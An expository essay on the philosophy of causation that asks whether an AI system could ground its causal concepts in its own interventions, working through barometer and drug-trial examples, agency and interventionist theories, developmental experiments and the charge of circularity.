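# Can an AI system ground its causal concepts in its own interventions?

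## What does it mean to ground a causal concept in one's own interventions?

People use a causal concept whenever they think of one thing as bringing about another, such as smoking causing cancer or a switch turning on a light. Philosophers have long disagreed about where the idea comes from. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people experience only one sort of event regularly following another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation*, Hume thought that the necessity people seem to find between the two is only an expectation that builds up through repetition.

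Manipulability theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, reply to Hume by starting from action rather than observation. They treat causes as means of changing their effects. Some defenders, such as Peter Menzies and Huw Price, explain causation through what a free agent could bring about. Others, chiefly the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, keep the link with manipulation but do not require an agent to do the manipulating. The dispute now also bears on AI systems, which learn a great deal from text that people wrote and then learn more by acting. Could such a system get its causal concepts from its own actions, and does it need to?

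### Seeing a barometer fall and making it fall

In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a drop in atmospheric pressure makes a barometer fall, and a storm often comes shortly afterwards. The barometer is a good predictor of the storm but does not cause it.

Suppose that pressure is low with probability 0.3. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise, and a storm comes with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

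| Pressure | Days | Days on which the barometer falls | Storms on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 270 | 216 |
| Not low | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 223 |

Anyone who sees the barometer fall should expect a storm with probability 223/340, or about 0.66. On days when it does not fall, the probability is about 0.13. These two numbers are enough to decide whether to take a coat.

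Now suppose that somebody pushes the needle down by hand every morning, whatever the weather. Pressure is still low on 300 of 1,000 days, and there are storms on 240 of those. There are also storms on 70 of the other 700 days. The probability of a storm is therefore 310 in 1,000, or 0.31, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | barometer falls) is the probability of a storm given that one observes the barometer fall, and it is 0.66. P(storm | do(barometer falls)) is the probability given that someone makes the barometer fall, and it is 0.31.

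Pushing the barometer's needle is an intervention: a change to one variable from outside the system, after which the variable's usual causes no longer set its value. Lowering the atmospheric pressure to lower the reading would not meet this definition, because the pressure would still be setting the reading. Many storms would follow the lower reading, and Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, calls this a badly designed experiment. A better experiment would use a randomising device, unconnected to the pressure, to decide where to set the needle. Medical trials randomise for the same reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a coin flip decides who gets a drug for high blood pressure, so that education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

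A causal graph is a way of drawing such a system, with a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. The graph here is barometer ← pressure → storm. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The graph also fixes how the probabilities fit together:

P(pressure, barometer, storm) = P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

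To represent an intervention on the barometer, we delete the arrow that points into it. In the formula, this means removing the middle factor and fixing the barometer at its new value. Summing the remaining terms over the two pressure states gives a storm probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Observing the barometer leaves every arrow in place, so a falling barometer raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to about 0.79, and with it the probability of a storm.

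A purely predictive model could contain only the figures 0.66 and 0.13. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a causal model as one that covers both what one will observe and what would happen under every intervention. If a learner contains such a model, researchers call the model a causal world model.

### A working test for having the concept

A learner can predict storms very well without having any concept of cause. As a working definition, it has the concept if it can distinguish seeing (0.66) from doing (0.31) and applies the same concept to its own acts, other agents' acts and events that nobody controls. The second requirement comes from Woodward, who grades causal understanding by how far it extends beyond the learner's own behaviour.

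Rats seem to distinguish between seeing an event and causing it. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) showed rats a light followed by a tone, and later the same light followed by food. The tone therefore predicted food without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. The researchers then added a lever to the chamber. For some rats, pressing it set off the tone, while others heard the tone at matching times regardless of what they did. The rats that produced the tone themselves checked the food trough less. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to someone who has just pressed their own doorbell and does not take the chime as a sign of a visitor.

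Researchers dispute whether the rats were reasoning about causes. Critics replied that a rat busy with a lever has less time for the trough. Bowers and Timberlake repeated the experiment with twenty rats, recording more kinds of behaviour at a much finer time scale. They replicated the original effect but found patterns that fitted neither explanation. They think a rat grabbing a lever is at a momentary peak of feeding motivation, which affects what it does next. Behaviour that matches the causal prediction is weak evidence of a causal concept when something simpler would also produce it.

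Generality is harder to achieve, at least for small children. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed 18 toddlers of about two and 18 preschoolers of about four a block that slid, apparently by itself, into a base, after which a toy aeroplane lit up and spun. A hidden confederate worked both. Sixteen children in each group learned the pattern well enough to look towards the plane when the block reached the base, even on a trial when the plane stayed still. An experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Ten of those sixteen preschoolers pushed the block to the base without further help, but none of the toddlers did.

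After a prompt, fourteen toddlers pushed the block into place, but none of them then looked up at the plane, whereas fourteen of the sixteen preschoolers did. Once the experimenters had shown the toddlers how to start the plane with the block, they did it repeatedly, so they were not bored or clumsy. In later versions, toddlers succeeded if a person moved the block, if the two objects touched directly, or if an adult described the events in causal words such as "make it go".

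These toddlers had been acting on things all their lives, but they still did not use a relation they had only watched to guide their own actions. So acting is apparently not enough, at that age, for a causal concept that covers events nobody controls, though a few words from an adult helped somewhat. We cannot tell from this experiment whether acting is necessary, since every child in it had a long history of acting.

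### What grounding adds

A dictionary might define "cause" as "bring about", "bring about" as "make happen", and "make happen" as "cause". A reader who understood none of these expressions would learn nothing from the definitions. This is an example of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares it to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. At least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) traces that meaning to sensorimotor capacity, the ability to perceive things and do things with them. Grounding is whatever connects a concept to the world, so that it is more than a word defined by other words.

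For "red", the connection plausibly runs through the sight of red things. "Cause" is less straightforward, because if Hume was right, nobody sees causing the way they see a colour. One perceptual candidate is the strong impression of causing that adults have when they see one object strike another and the second move off, which the psychologist Albert Michotte studied. But Bonawitz and colleagues note a suspicion among philosophers and psychologists that this impression belongs to the visual system and has little to do with causal knowledge in general.

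The other candidate is the learner's own action. Woodward describes a baby with a string running from its leg to a mobile. The mobile moves when the baby kicks and stays still when the baby does. A learner's concept of cause is grounded in its own interventions if the concept is connected to the world through many such episodes, involving many actions and objects. The connection could instead come from watching, or from what people who have acted say. Passing the working test does not show which of these happened, because the test measures what a learner can do with the concept, not where the concept came from.

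### How AI systems learn, and whose interventions they learn from

Developers train current AI systems in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, is passive. A model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection, and nothing it does affects what the collection contains. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model acts by writing an answer, running a program or operating software, and the training procedure reinforces whatever earned a high score. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists supervised and unsupervised learning, which closely resemble pretraining, under "seeing", and multi-armed bandits under "doing". In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and finds out what each choice yields.

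That pairing doesn't quite hold for text, because people write about what they have done. A published drug trial describes interventions, and so does a programmer's note that deleting a certain line stopped a crash. For a model pretrained on such text, these are recorded interventions, meaning that someone else made them and the training data describes what was done and what resulted. If the model itself deletes the line, reruns the program and reads the output, the intervention is its own, because the model chose it, carried it out and observed the result. A passively trained model can therefore have many recorded interventions in its training data without having made any of its own.

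Recorded interventions are useful only if the learner can tell them from observations. Suppose someone keeps a logbook of barometer readings and storms, but on half of the days sets the needle high or low by tossing a coin, and doesn't note which days those were. The probability of a storm is 0.66 when an untouched barometer reads low, and 0.31 when the keeper has set it low. Counting storms on all the days with a low reading would give 0.45, which is wrong for both cases. Written reports usually mark interventions with phrases like "we set" or "assigned at random". A learner that moves the needle itself doesn't need these labels, provided it keeps track of its own actions.

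### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about causation and action often conflate three claims that have different grounds. The definitional claim is that agency or intervention explains what it is to be a cause. The acquisition claim is that a thinker can acquire the concept of cause only by acting. The evidence claim is that interventions give a learner information about causal structure that observation cannot. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

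A pharmacologist might insist on randomised trials because she thinks that patient records alone will never show whether a drug works. She accepts the evidence claim. She may also believe that babies are born with the concept of causation, and that causing consists in transmitting something such as energy, as do the process theorists described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, reports that critics made a similar point against the theory he developed with Menzies. They granted that experiments are an invaluable source of evidence about causes, but denied that agency therefore belongs in the analysis of causal claims.

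Woodward shows that one can hold the definitional claim without the acquisition claim. On his account, anyone who says that X causes Y is committed to the claim that Y would change under some possible intervention on X. He adds that this concerns the content of causal claims and not how people learn them; people also learn about causes from passive observation and instruction. In a passage that Price quotes from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen*, he says that built-in neural mechanisms also help people acquire the concept itself. Someone who agreed with all this could still reject the evidence claim by arguing that sufficiently complete observation always settles what an intervention would do. It does in the barometer case, where an observer who also records the pressure, and knows that it is the confounder, finds that storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 whatever the reading.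 The observer can then work out the figure of 0.31 without touching the needle.

One can also hold the acquisition claim on its own. Even if a child can get the concept of heat only by touching warm things, physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, not by touch. Similarly, one might think that only creatures that push and pull things form the idea of a cause, but that causes existed long before any such creature, and that a creature with the idea can learn as much from good observations as from experiments. The experience required is practical, so reading about interventions would not count. Price likens it to the "teaching experience" in a job advertisement, which candidates get by teaching, not by sitting in on lessons.

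Woodward remarks that an organism that could only watch would have no need for a notion of cause. As long as the correlation holds steady, the figure of 0.66 is equally useful to it whether barometers cause storms or merely share a cause with them. This does not establish the acquisition claim, because such an organism might still be able to learn the notion, particularly if its data include other people's experiments.

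The evidence claim is the easiest of the three to make precise. Suppose someone records the barometer and the weather but not the pressure. A rival model with a single arrow, barometer → storm, fits those records perfectly if the barometer falls on 34 per cent of days and storms follow with probability 0.66 when it falls and 0.13 when it does not. More records of the same kind, however many, will not distinguish the two models. Pushing the needle down for thirty days very probably would, since the rival model predicts about twenty storms and the true model about nine. These predictions are the same whoever pushes the needle, so a reliable report of someone else's thirty days would serve just as well.

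## Can causation be defined by what an agent could bring about?

Pushing a barometer's needle down is a good way to find out whether barometers cause storms. Agency theories go further and use intervention to define causation. They hold that "A causes B" means that an agent could bring about B by bringing about A. Menzies and Price developed the fullest version in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), but philosophers had been arguing about the underlying idea for more than two centuries.

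### The will, handles and recipes

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume considered and rejected the idea that people get their concept of power from feeling their own will move their limbs. If people felt the power itself, he argued, they would know how far it reached and how it worked. But only experience teaches them that they can move their fingers at will and not their livers, and someone whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it as confidently as ever. The will also acts first on nerves and muscles, which most people know nothing about. Hume concluded that willing and moving are another pair of events that experience shows going together.

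Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, finds a different view in Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, who held that causal power implies the power to choose otherwise. Explicit agency theories came only in the twentieth century, after Bertrand Russell argued that advanced physics has no use for causes. Its equations let a physicist calculate a system's earlier states from its later ones as well as the reverse. Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, reads the agency approach largely as a reply to Russell. If causes are missing from fundamental physics, perhaps they belong to the practice of people trying to get things done.

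Hugo Dingler (1938) and R. G. Collingwood (1940) were probably the first to methodically develop the idea that causation can be defined by what an agent could bring about, according to *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*. Collingwood thought that "cause" had three senses. Historians use it for whatever gives a person a motive to act. Theoretical scientists use it for a condition that guarantees its effect whatever else is the case, a sense he considered incoherent. Doctors and engineers use it for something that people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent something else. Later agency theories descend from this practical sense.

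Collingwood's example is a car that skids on a corner and overturns. The driver says the cause was taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the design of the car. Each names the condition he could change. Van Aken reports Collingwood's conclusion that "for a mere spectator, there are no causes". On Strandin's reading, the choice of which condition to call the cause depends on a point of view, but the conditions themselves do not. Even so, the definition awkwardly implies that a geneticist who traces a disease to a mutation nobody can treat has not found its cause.

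Douglas Gasking, in *Causation and Recipes* (1955), used the same link with action to explain why causes differ from effects. When iron is hot enough to glow, the heat and the glow are simultaneous, and a physicist could infer either from the other, so neither timing nor the laws of physics settles which is the cause. Gasking answered that people make iron glow by using a general technique for heating things, such as putting them on a fire, but have no general technique for making things glow that they could use to heat iron. For Gasking, knowing that heat causes the glow is having something like a recipe. Unlike Collingwood, he wanted to extend causal claims to events that nobody can manipulate.

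Georg Henrik von Wright (1971) defined causation in the first person. To say that p causes q is to say that I could bring about q if I could do p. To apply this to the eruption of Vesuvius, which nobody could have produced, he broke the disaster into smaller steps, such as a falling stone killing a man or a roof collapsing under a load. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* objects that this approach doesn't work for the attraction between galaxies, unless one can say how it resembles things people do handle. Von Wright also held that we grasp cause and effect only through the idea of doing things, so he accepted the acquisition claim as well as the definitional one.

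Von Wright also saw that the experimenter must produce p on an occasion when she is sure it would not have happened anyway. In the barometer case, storms follow on 13 per cent of the days when the needle stays up. If the experimenter picks some of these days at random and pushes the needle down, storms will follow on 13 per cent of them too. Von Wright's rule then correctly implies that the needle's fall does not cause storms, but only because she picks the days at random.

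### Menzies and Price's definition

Menzies and Price's thesis is that A causes a separate event B if and only if a free agent could use A as an effective means of bringing about B. They used probabilities to make "effective means" precise. The agent probability of B given A, written P_A(B), is the probability that B would have if the agent chose to realise A. The supposition is that A begins with this free choice and not with whatever usually leads to A. P_not-A(B) is the corresponding probability if the agent chose to prevent A. Then A is an effective means to B, and so a cause of B, exactly when

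P_A(B) > P_not-A(B)

This inequality comes from the theory of rational choice. Suppose that an agent cares about nothing except whether B happens, and let B be worth b to her and its absence n, where b is greater than n. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = P_A(B) × b + (1 − P_A(B)) × n = n + P_A(B) × (b − n)

EU(not-A) = n + P_not-A(B) × (b − n)

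Subtracting one from the other gives

EU(A) − EU(not-A) = (P_A(B) − P_not-A(B)) × (b − n)

Since b − n is positive, doing A has the higher expected utility exactly when P_A(B) exceeds P_not-A(B). It doesn't matter how much she wants B, as long as she wants it and nothing else is at stake. So A causes B exactly when it would be rational for such an agent to do A.

Most people would accept that causes and rational means go together in this way, but would explain it in the opposite direction, saying that taking aspirin for a headache is rational because aspirin relieves headaches. Price and Liu ask whether the causal connection makes the act rational, or whether the rationality of the act somehow constitutes the causal connection. An agency theorist who wants a definition has to give the second answer, but the algebra is equally compatible with both.

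The definition handles the barometer case well. The agent probability of a storm is 0.31 whether an agent pushes the needle down every morning or holds it up, so the barometer does not cause storms. If some agent could set the atmospheric pressure, the agent probability of a storm would be 0.8 for low pressure and 0.1 otherwise, so low pressure does cause storms.

A theory that defined causes only as events that make other events more probable would wrongly count a falling barometer as a cause of storms, because storms follow a falling barometer with probability 0.66 and a steady one with probability 0.13. Such theories usually add a clause to exclude correlations that disappear after accounting for an earlier common cause. Menzies and Price's definition needs no such clause and doesn't mention air pressure. Price recalls in a later commentary that this was one of the theory's attractions.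 The definition removes the spurious correlations by using an agent's probabilities, which can differ from an onlooker's.

Whether the theory counts A as a cause of B can depend on which probability is compared with P_A(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as using the ordinary probability of B, which makes no difference in the barometer case because that probability is also 0.31. But suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.8 in the half of patients who carry a certain gene, and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3 in the rest. Doctors test for the gene and give the drug only to carriers, so 80 per cent of all patients recover. For an agent who has to treat everyone or no one, P_A(recovery) is 0.55 and P_not-A(recovery) is 0.5. The 1993 definition compares these two probabilities, so it counts the drug as a cause of recovery, at least on average. If P_A(recovery)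 is compared with the ordinary probability of 0.8 instead, the drug would seem to prevent recovery.

### Does the agent need to know about causes already?

Two theories of rational choice differ on where the agent's probabilities come from. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that, as evidence, makes good outcomes most probable. Its critics say this is bad advice when a correlation is spurious. Someone who dreads storms and takes the figures 0.66 and 0.13 from the weather records would hold the needle up every morning. Under causal decision theory, agents consider only what their acts would cause. This avoids the mistake with the needle, but using it to define causation would be circular.

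Price's solution was to keep evidential decision theory and deny that it gives the bad advice. In the abstract of *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991), on PhilArchive, he says that spurious correlations have long troubled probabilistic theories of causation and that the case for causal decision theory also depends on them. The figures 0.66 and 0.13 apply when the weather has moved the needle. An agent about to move the needle herself knows that its position will depend on her choice, so it will give her no evidence about the pressure. She should expect a storm with probability 0.31 whichever way she sets it.

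Menzies did not agree that evidential decision theory was enough. The disagreement affects how much the definition explains. The definition starts from something simpler than causation if an agent can work out P_A(B) just by treating her choice as free, but not if she must first know that barometer needles don't influence the weather.

### Causes of single events

The examples so far have concerned kinds of event, such as falling barometers, but people also make causal claims about single events. Suppose that Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and an onlooker says that her throw broke it. The throw has already happened, so no agent can now bring it about or prevent it. An agency theorist might reply that the onlooker is relying on a general belief that throwing stones at bottles makes them more likely to break. Alternatively, the theorist might say that the relevant probabilities are the ones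 that held just before the throw.

Neither reply works if there is a second thrower. Billy throws at the same moment as Suzy, just as accurately but not quite as hard. Her stone breaks the bottle, and his passes through the place where it stood. The general belief about throwing stones applies to both of them, so it would make Billy's throw a cause too. Going back to the moment before they throw doesn't distinguish the two throws either. If each thrower hits the bottle 90 per cent of the time, it breaks with probability 0.99 when both throw and 0.9 when only one does, so each throw raises the probability by 0.09.

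One could instead look at the steps between each throw and the bottle breaking. Suzy's throw led to her stone hitting the bottle, which broke it, whereas Billy's stone never touched anything. This gives the right answer but assumes that causation always passes along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say the boulder caused the hiker to survive. People also make causal claims without knowing the steps.

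A more promising repair is to hold fixed a fact about what happened, here that Billy's stone did not touch the bottle. The bottle then breaks if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Billy's throw makes no such difference if we hold fixed that Suzy's stone hit. Interventionists handle such cases roughly this way, and an agency theorist could probably do the same, since an agent could in principle catch Billy's stone in mid-air.

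Causes that make their effects less likely are harder for an agency theory to accommodate. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it off course, and the ball curls round the slope and drops in. The kick caused the hole-in-one, but a golfer who wanted one would not arrange for a squirrel to kick the ball. The kick would be an excellent means if it were described precisely enough, including its force and angle and the slope of the green. The theorist then has to say how precise a description should be, without relying on prior knowledge of what caused what. Schulz's dissertation defending the agency approach includes a separate notion of a "token level cause" and a "principle of precise specification of events".

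Other probabilistic theories of causation face the same difficulties. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, Glynn (2011) describes it as well known that some causes don't raise the probability of their effects and that some events raise the probability of others without causing them. He adds that the more sophisticated probabilistic theories handle many of these cases only by excluding other possibilities. The single-event cases therefore give little reason to prefer another probabilistic theory, but they suggest that Menzies and Price's definition suits "smoking causes cancer" better than "his smoking caused his cancer".

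### When a free act is not enough

The definition can give wrong answers even about general claims, because it depends heavily on what counts as a free act. Menzies and Price pointed to everyone's experience of acting rather than defining a free act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the two usual accounts of freedom and concludes that neither meets the definition's needs.

Many philosophers call an act free if it comes from the agent's own choice and nobody forces it. Suppose an experimenter reads the atmospheric pressure every morning and freely decides to set the barometer low when the pressure is low, and high otherwise. Storms follow her low settings with probability 0.8 and her high settings with probability 0.1, a stronger correlation than an untouched barometer would show. The barometer still doesn't cause the storms, even though she chose every setting freely.

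Other philosophers call an act free only if no earlier event caused it, or at least if none determined it. This stricter requirement doesn't help, because a choice that nothing determines can still match the pressure day after day. If the experimenter could have set the needle high on any of the low-pressure mornings but never did, her records would look the same.

Menzies and Price can answer that agent probabilities belong to the agent's own perspective. The experimenter has read the pressure, so on a low-pressure morning she should expect a storm with probability 0.8 however she sets the needle. She therefore has no reason to treat setting the needle as a means of producing storms. Only someone who saw her record but didn't know about her habit would be misled.

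This answer fails if the agent doesn't know what is influencing her. In a passage that Price quotes, Woodward describes a badly designed drug trial in which the patients' health subconsciously affects an experimenter's decisions about who gets the drug. The decisions are voluntary, and the experimenter may well think they are unconnected with anything else. If healthier patients tend to get the drug, treated patients will recover more often than untreated ones, even if the drug is useless.

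Price's 1991 paper suggests in places a further condition, that the free act must not be correlated with any other cause of A. This rules out the experimenter who reads the pressure, since pressure normally helps determine the needle's position. It also rules out the trial, where the patients' health was among the causes of their taking the drug. An experimenter who decided by tossing a coin would meet the condition. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the condition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a free action. A randomising machine could meet it, and a person acting freely might not.

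The condition also does not deal with one kind of case. Suppose that a drug has no effect on an illness, but that receiving any pill makes patients feel cared for, which raises their recovery rate from 40 to 60 per cent. A researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug and gives the other patients nothing. Her act is free, and the coin makes it independent of everything else that might lead a patient to take the drug. P_A(recovery) is 0.6 and P_not-A(recovery) is 0.4, so according to the definition the drug causes recovery. But giving patients the drug helped them only by making them feel cared for. If the researcher gave the other patients a dummy pill, as she would in a real trial, 60 per cent of both groups would recover.

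Price accepts that cases like this show that not every free action is an intervention. He replies that causal judgements based on acting resemble judgements of colour. People rely on them at first and learn to correct them, as a shopper learns to check a tie in daylight. Someone who wrongly credits the drug can discover the mistake through another action, by handing out dummy pills next time. This is a believable account of how people improve their causal beliefs, but a less convincing defence of the definition. The definition would now have to refer to what free acts would show once people had made all the right corrections, and to say which corrections are right.

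Price no longer wants to define causation by what an agent could bring about. He says that Menzies was always more of a metaphysician than he was, and that the wording of their joint paper was partly a compromise. He would now call the project philosophical anthropology. It aims to explain why creatures in our situation think and talk in causal terms, and the placebo case does not undermine that aim. But explaining this is different from saying what causation is, and it is more relevant to the acquisition claim than to the definitional claim.

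Strandin thinks the most important objection to the earlier agency theories is that their conditions are too weak, rather than that they are circular or centred on human beings. An event can satisfy the conditions without being a cause, as the inert drug does. The natural fix is to require that the agent's act affect B only through A, if at all, and Woodward's account of interventions includes a condition like this. But "affect" is a causal word, as is "cause" in Price's proviso, so a definition of causation that includes either requirement relies on the notion it is supposed to explain.

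## Is it circular to explain causation through intervention?

Someone who explains "A causes B" by saying that an agent could bring about B by bringing about A has used the notion of causing to explain causing, because "bring about" is a causal verb. So are "make", "produce" and "push". To push a barometer's needle down, for example, is to cause it to move.

Circularity is an obvious problem for a definition, and it may also be a problem for the idea that people acquire the concept of cause by acting. Price divides this second objection into two steps. According to an agency theory, people must grasp agency before they can grasp causation. But agency is itself a causal notion, so nobody could grasp it first. If both steps are right, anyone who starts without the two concepts can never acquire either.

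### Pearl's and Woodward's definitions of an intervention

Interventionists leave the agent out, which might look like a way of escaping the circle. In fact it makes the circle wider.

Pearl describes a system by a set of equations, one for each variable:

X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)

Here Pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i that the model includes, and U_i for all the influences it leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which one could disrupt without disturbing the others. An intervention on X_i replaces its equation with X_i = x_i and leaves the other equations unchanged.

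An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers added, shows what this achieves. Suppose that

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W is 3U + V. Replacing the second equation with this one doesn't change the predicted observations of X, Y and Z. But if an intervention sets Y to 10, Z becomes X + 30 + V under the original pair and stays at 7X + W under the new pair. Both pairs imply the same correlations, but Y causes Z only in the original pair. The right pair is the one that correctly predicts the result of the intervention.

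A modeller has to know which equations represent separate mechanisms before she can say what replacing one of them would leave unchanged. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including any mechanism by which X influences Y. So if we want to use interventions to say what it is for X to cause Y, we seem to need the answer in advance.

Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y as an event I that meets four conditions, without mentioning the relation between X and Y. In the table, X is the position of a barometer's needle, Y is whether there is a storm, and italics mark the causal terms.

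| | Condition | How someone moving the needle could break it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | I is the only *cause* of X, and cuts X off from its usual *causes* | She nudges the needle but leaves it connected, so the pressure still moves it |
| M2 | I does not *directly cause* Y by a *route* that bypasses X | Her equipment also seeds the clouds |
| M3 | Nothing that *affects* Y by a *route* bypassing X also *causes* I | She reads the pressure first and sets the needle to match |
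| M4 | I does not alter any *causes* of Y, except those on the *path* from I through X to Y | Her equipment also lowers the atmospheric pressure |

Condition M2 excludes the placebo case. Woodward has since relaxed M1. Strandin explains that a "soft" intervention, which shifts the probabilities of X while X's usual causes still operate, can also show whether X affects Y.

Agency theories assume one kind of causal fact, that agents bring things about. Woodward's conditions also require facts about what else influences X, what else the intervention affects, and what caused the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that critics who called manipulability theories circular had "understated their case".

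### Learning "bringing about" from examples

Menzies and Price accepted the first of Price's two steps, that people need to grasp agency before causation, but rejected the second, that grasping agency requires already having a causal concept. People can learn the word "red" by ostension, which means that someone points at some red things and the learner, who is built to find them alike, catches on. Menzies and Price thought people learn what "bringing about" is in much the same way, from their own early experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another.

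They also described the relevant experiences without using a causal word. In each one, a person acts, and then an event occurs that she wanted and believed to be more probable given the act. This reasonably answers the charge about acquisition, but the description lets in some bad samples. Suppose a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a timer and the button isn't connected to anything. She wants the lights to change, believes they are more likely to change if she presses, and then sees them change. Her experience fits the description, although she didn't bring about the change.

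She could find this out by sometimes not pressing, since the lights would change just as soon. So the learner needs occasions on which it held back as well as successes, and some built-in tendency to compare the two. A learner with no causal knowledge could have all of this, so it would not need a causal concept to get started, but it would not be getting the concept from the feeling of success alone.

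Ostension doesn't help with the definition. Price grants that someone might ask what a world must contain for it to have any causes. He says that answering "agents" would be like saying that bricks have to be made from a special kind of brick. But he doesn't think he and Menzies were trying to answer that question.

### Being an agent without the concept of agency

Price now prefers to reject the first step. His anthropological project requires only that our ancestors were agents, not that they thought of themselves as agents. He imagines early humans who grunt "red" when they have what a modern theorist would call a seeing-red response. Only the theorist needs the notion of a seeing-red response. Similarly, a theorist can freely use causal terms to describe people's actions while explaining how those people first came to talk about causes.

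This removes the circularity from the acquisition claim, which helps the case that a learner could acquire causal concepts without already having any. But a creature might form habits that connect its own acts with their results without ever coming to think that wind causes waves. Price says that a full defence of the view he and Menzies held would require studying how a learner gets from tracking the results of its own acts to recognising the same relation in other agents' acts and in nature.

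His reply also depends on what an agent is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that is itself causal. An agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it could find this out. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left over many trials, a mouse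 that wants cheese will learn to go left. The mouse will also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each ordinary variable a "mechanism variable", which controls how that variable depends on the others. The slipperiness of the ice, the usual location of the cheese and the mouse's rule for choosing are all mechanism variables. Experiments show that changing either of the first two changes the mouse's rule. Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it evidently cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

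The procedure consists entirely of interventions, and Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter already has a specified way of setting each variable. One therefore can't combine their definition of an agent with an agency theory's definition of a cause, because each would depend on the other. Price's later project can use their definition of an agent without this circularity, since the causal vocabulary belongs to the theorist.

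Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The learned policy is frozen once training stops and generally won't adapt, so the agent is the training process. If we applied Price's account to such a system, the acting that matters would therefore have happened in training. But a frozen language model that changes its plan when told that a command now does something else would seem to qualify as an agent by itself, much as a person would.

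*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that, in the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables but not if it omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. It proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead. If the objection is right, whether something counts as an agent depends partly on how the modeller draws the graph, which is awkward for a theory that explains causal concepts in terms of agents.

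### Using some causal facts to find others

Woodward admits that his account explains causal claims in causal terms, but denies that this makes it empty. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. On Woodward's account, the failure caused the death, because the plant would have lived if an intervention had made the gardener water it. A theory that defines causation as the transfer of energy or something similar implies that the failure did not cause the death, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. Woodward's account must have some content, since it conflicts with other theories about particular cases.

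He also denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether the barometer's needle causes storms, an experimenter needs to know that her hand moves the needle, that her coin doesn't depend on the pressure and that her pushing doesn't set off storms in some other way. These are causal facts, but none is the one she wants to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if recognising a good experiment meant already knowing its result.

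This seems right about any single experiment. Someone with a balance and a set of known weights can weigh a parcel without already knowing what it weighs. But they can't learn from the balance what weight is, or how anyone came to know the first weight in the set. Strandin raises the first of these problems for Woodward's account. He argues that it is viciously circular as a definition because it explains each causal claim by means of others, even though no claim appears directly in its own explanation. He would keep part of it as a theory of what people may infer when an intervention takes place.

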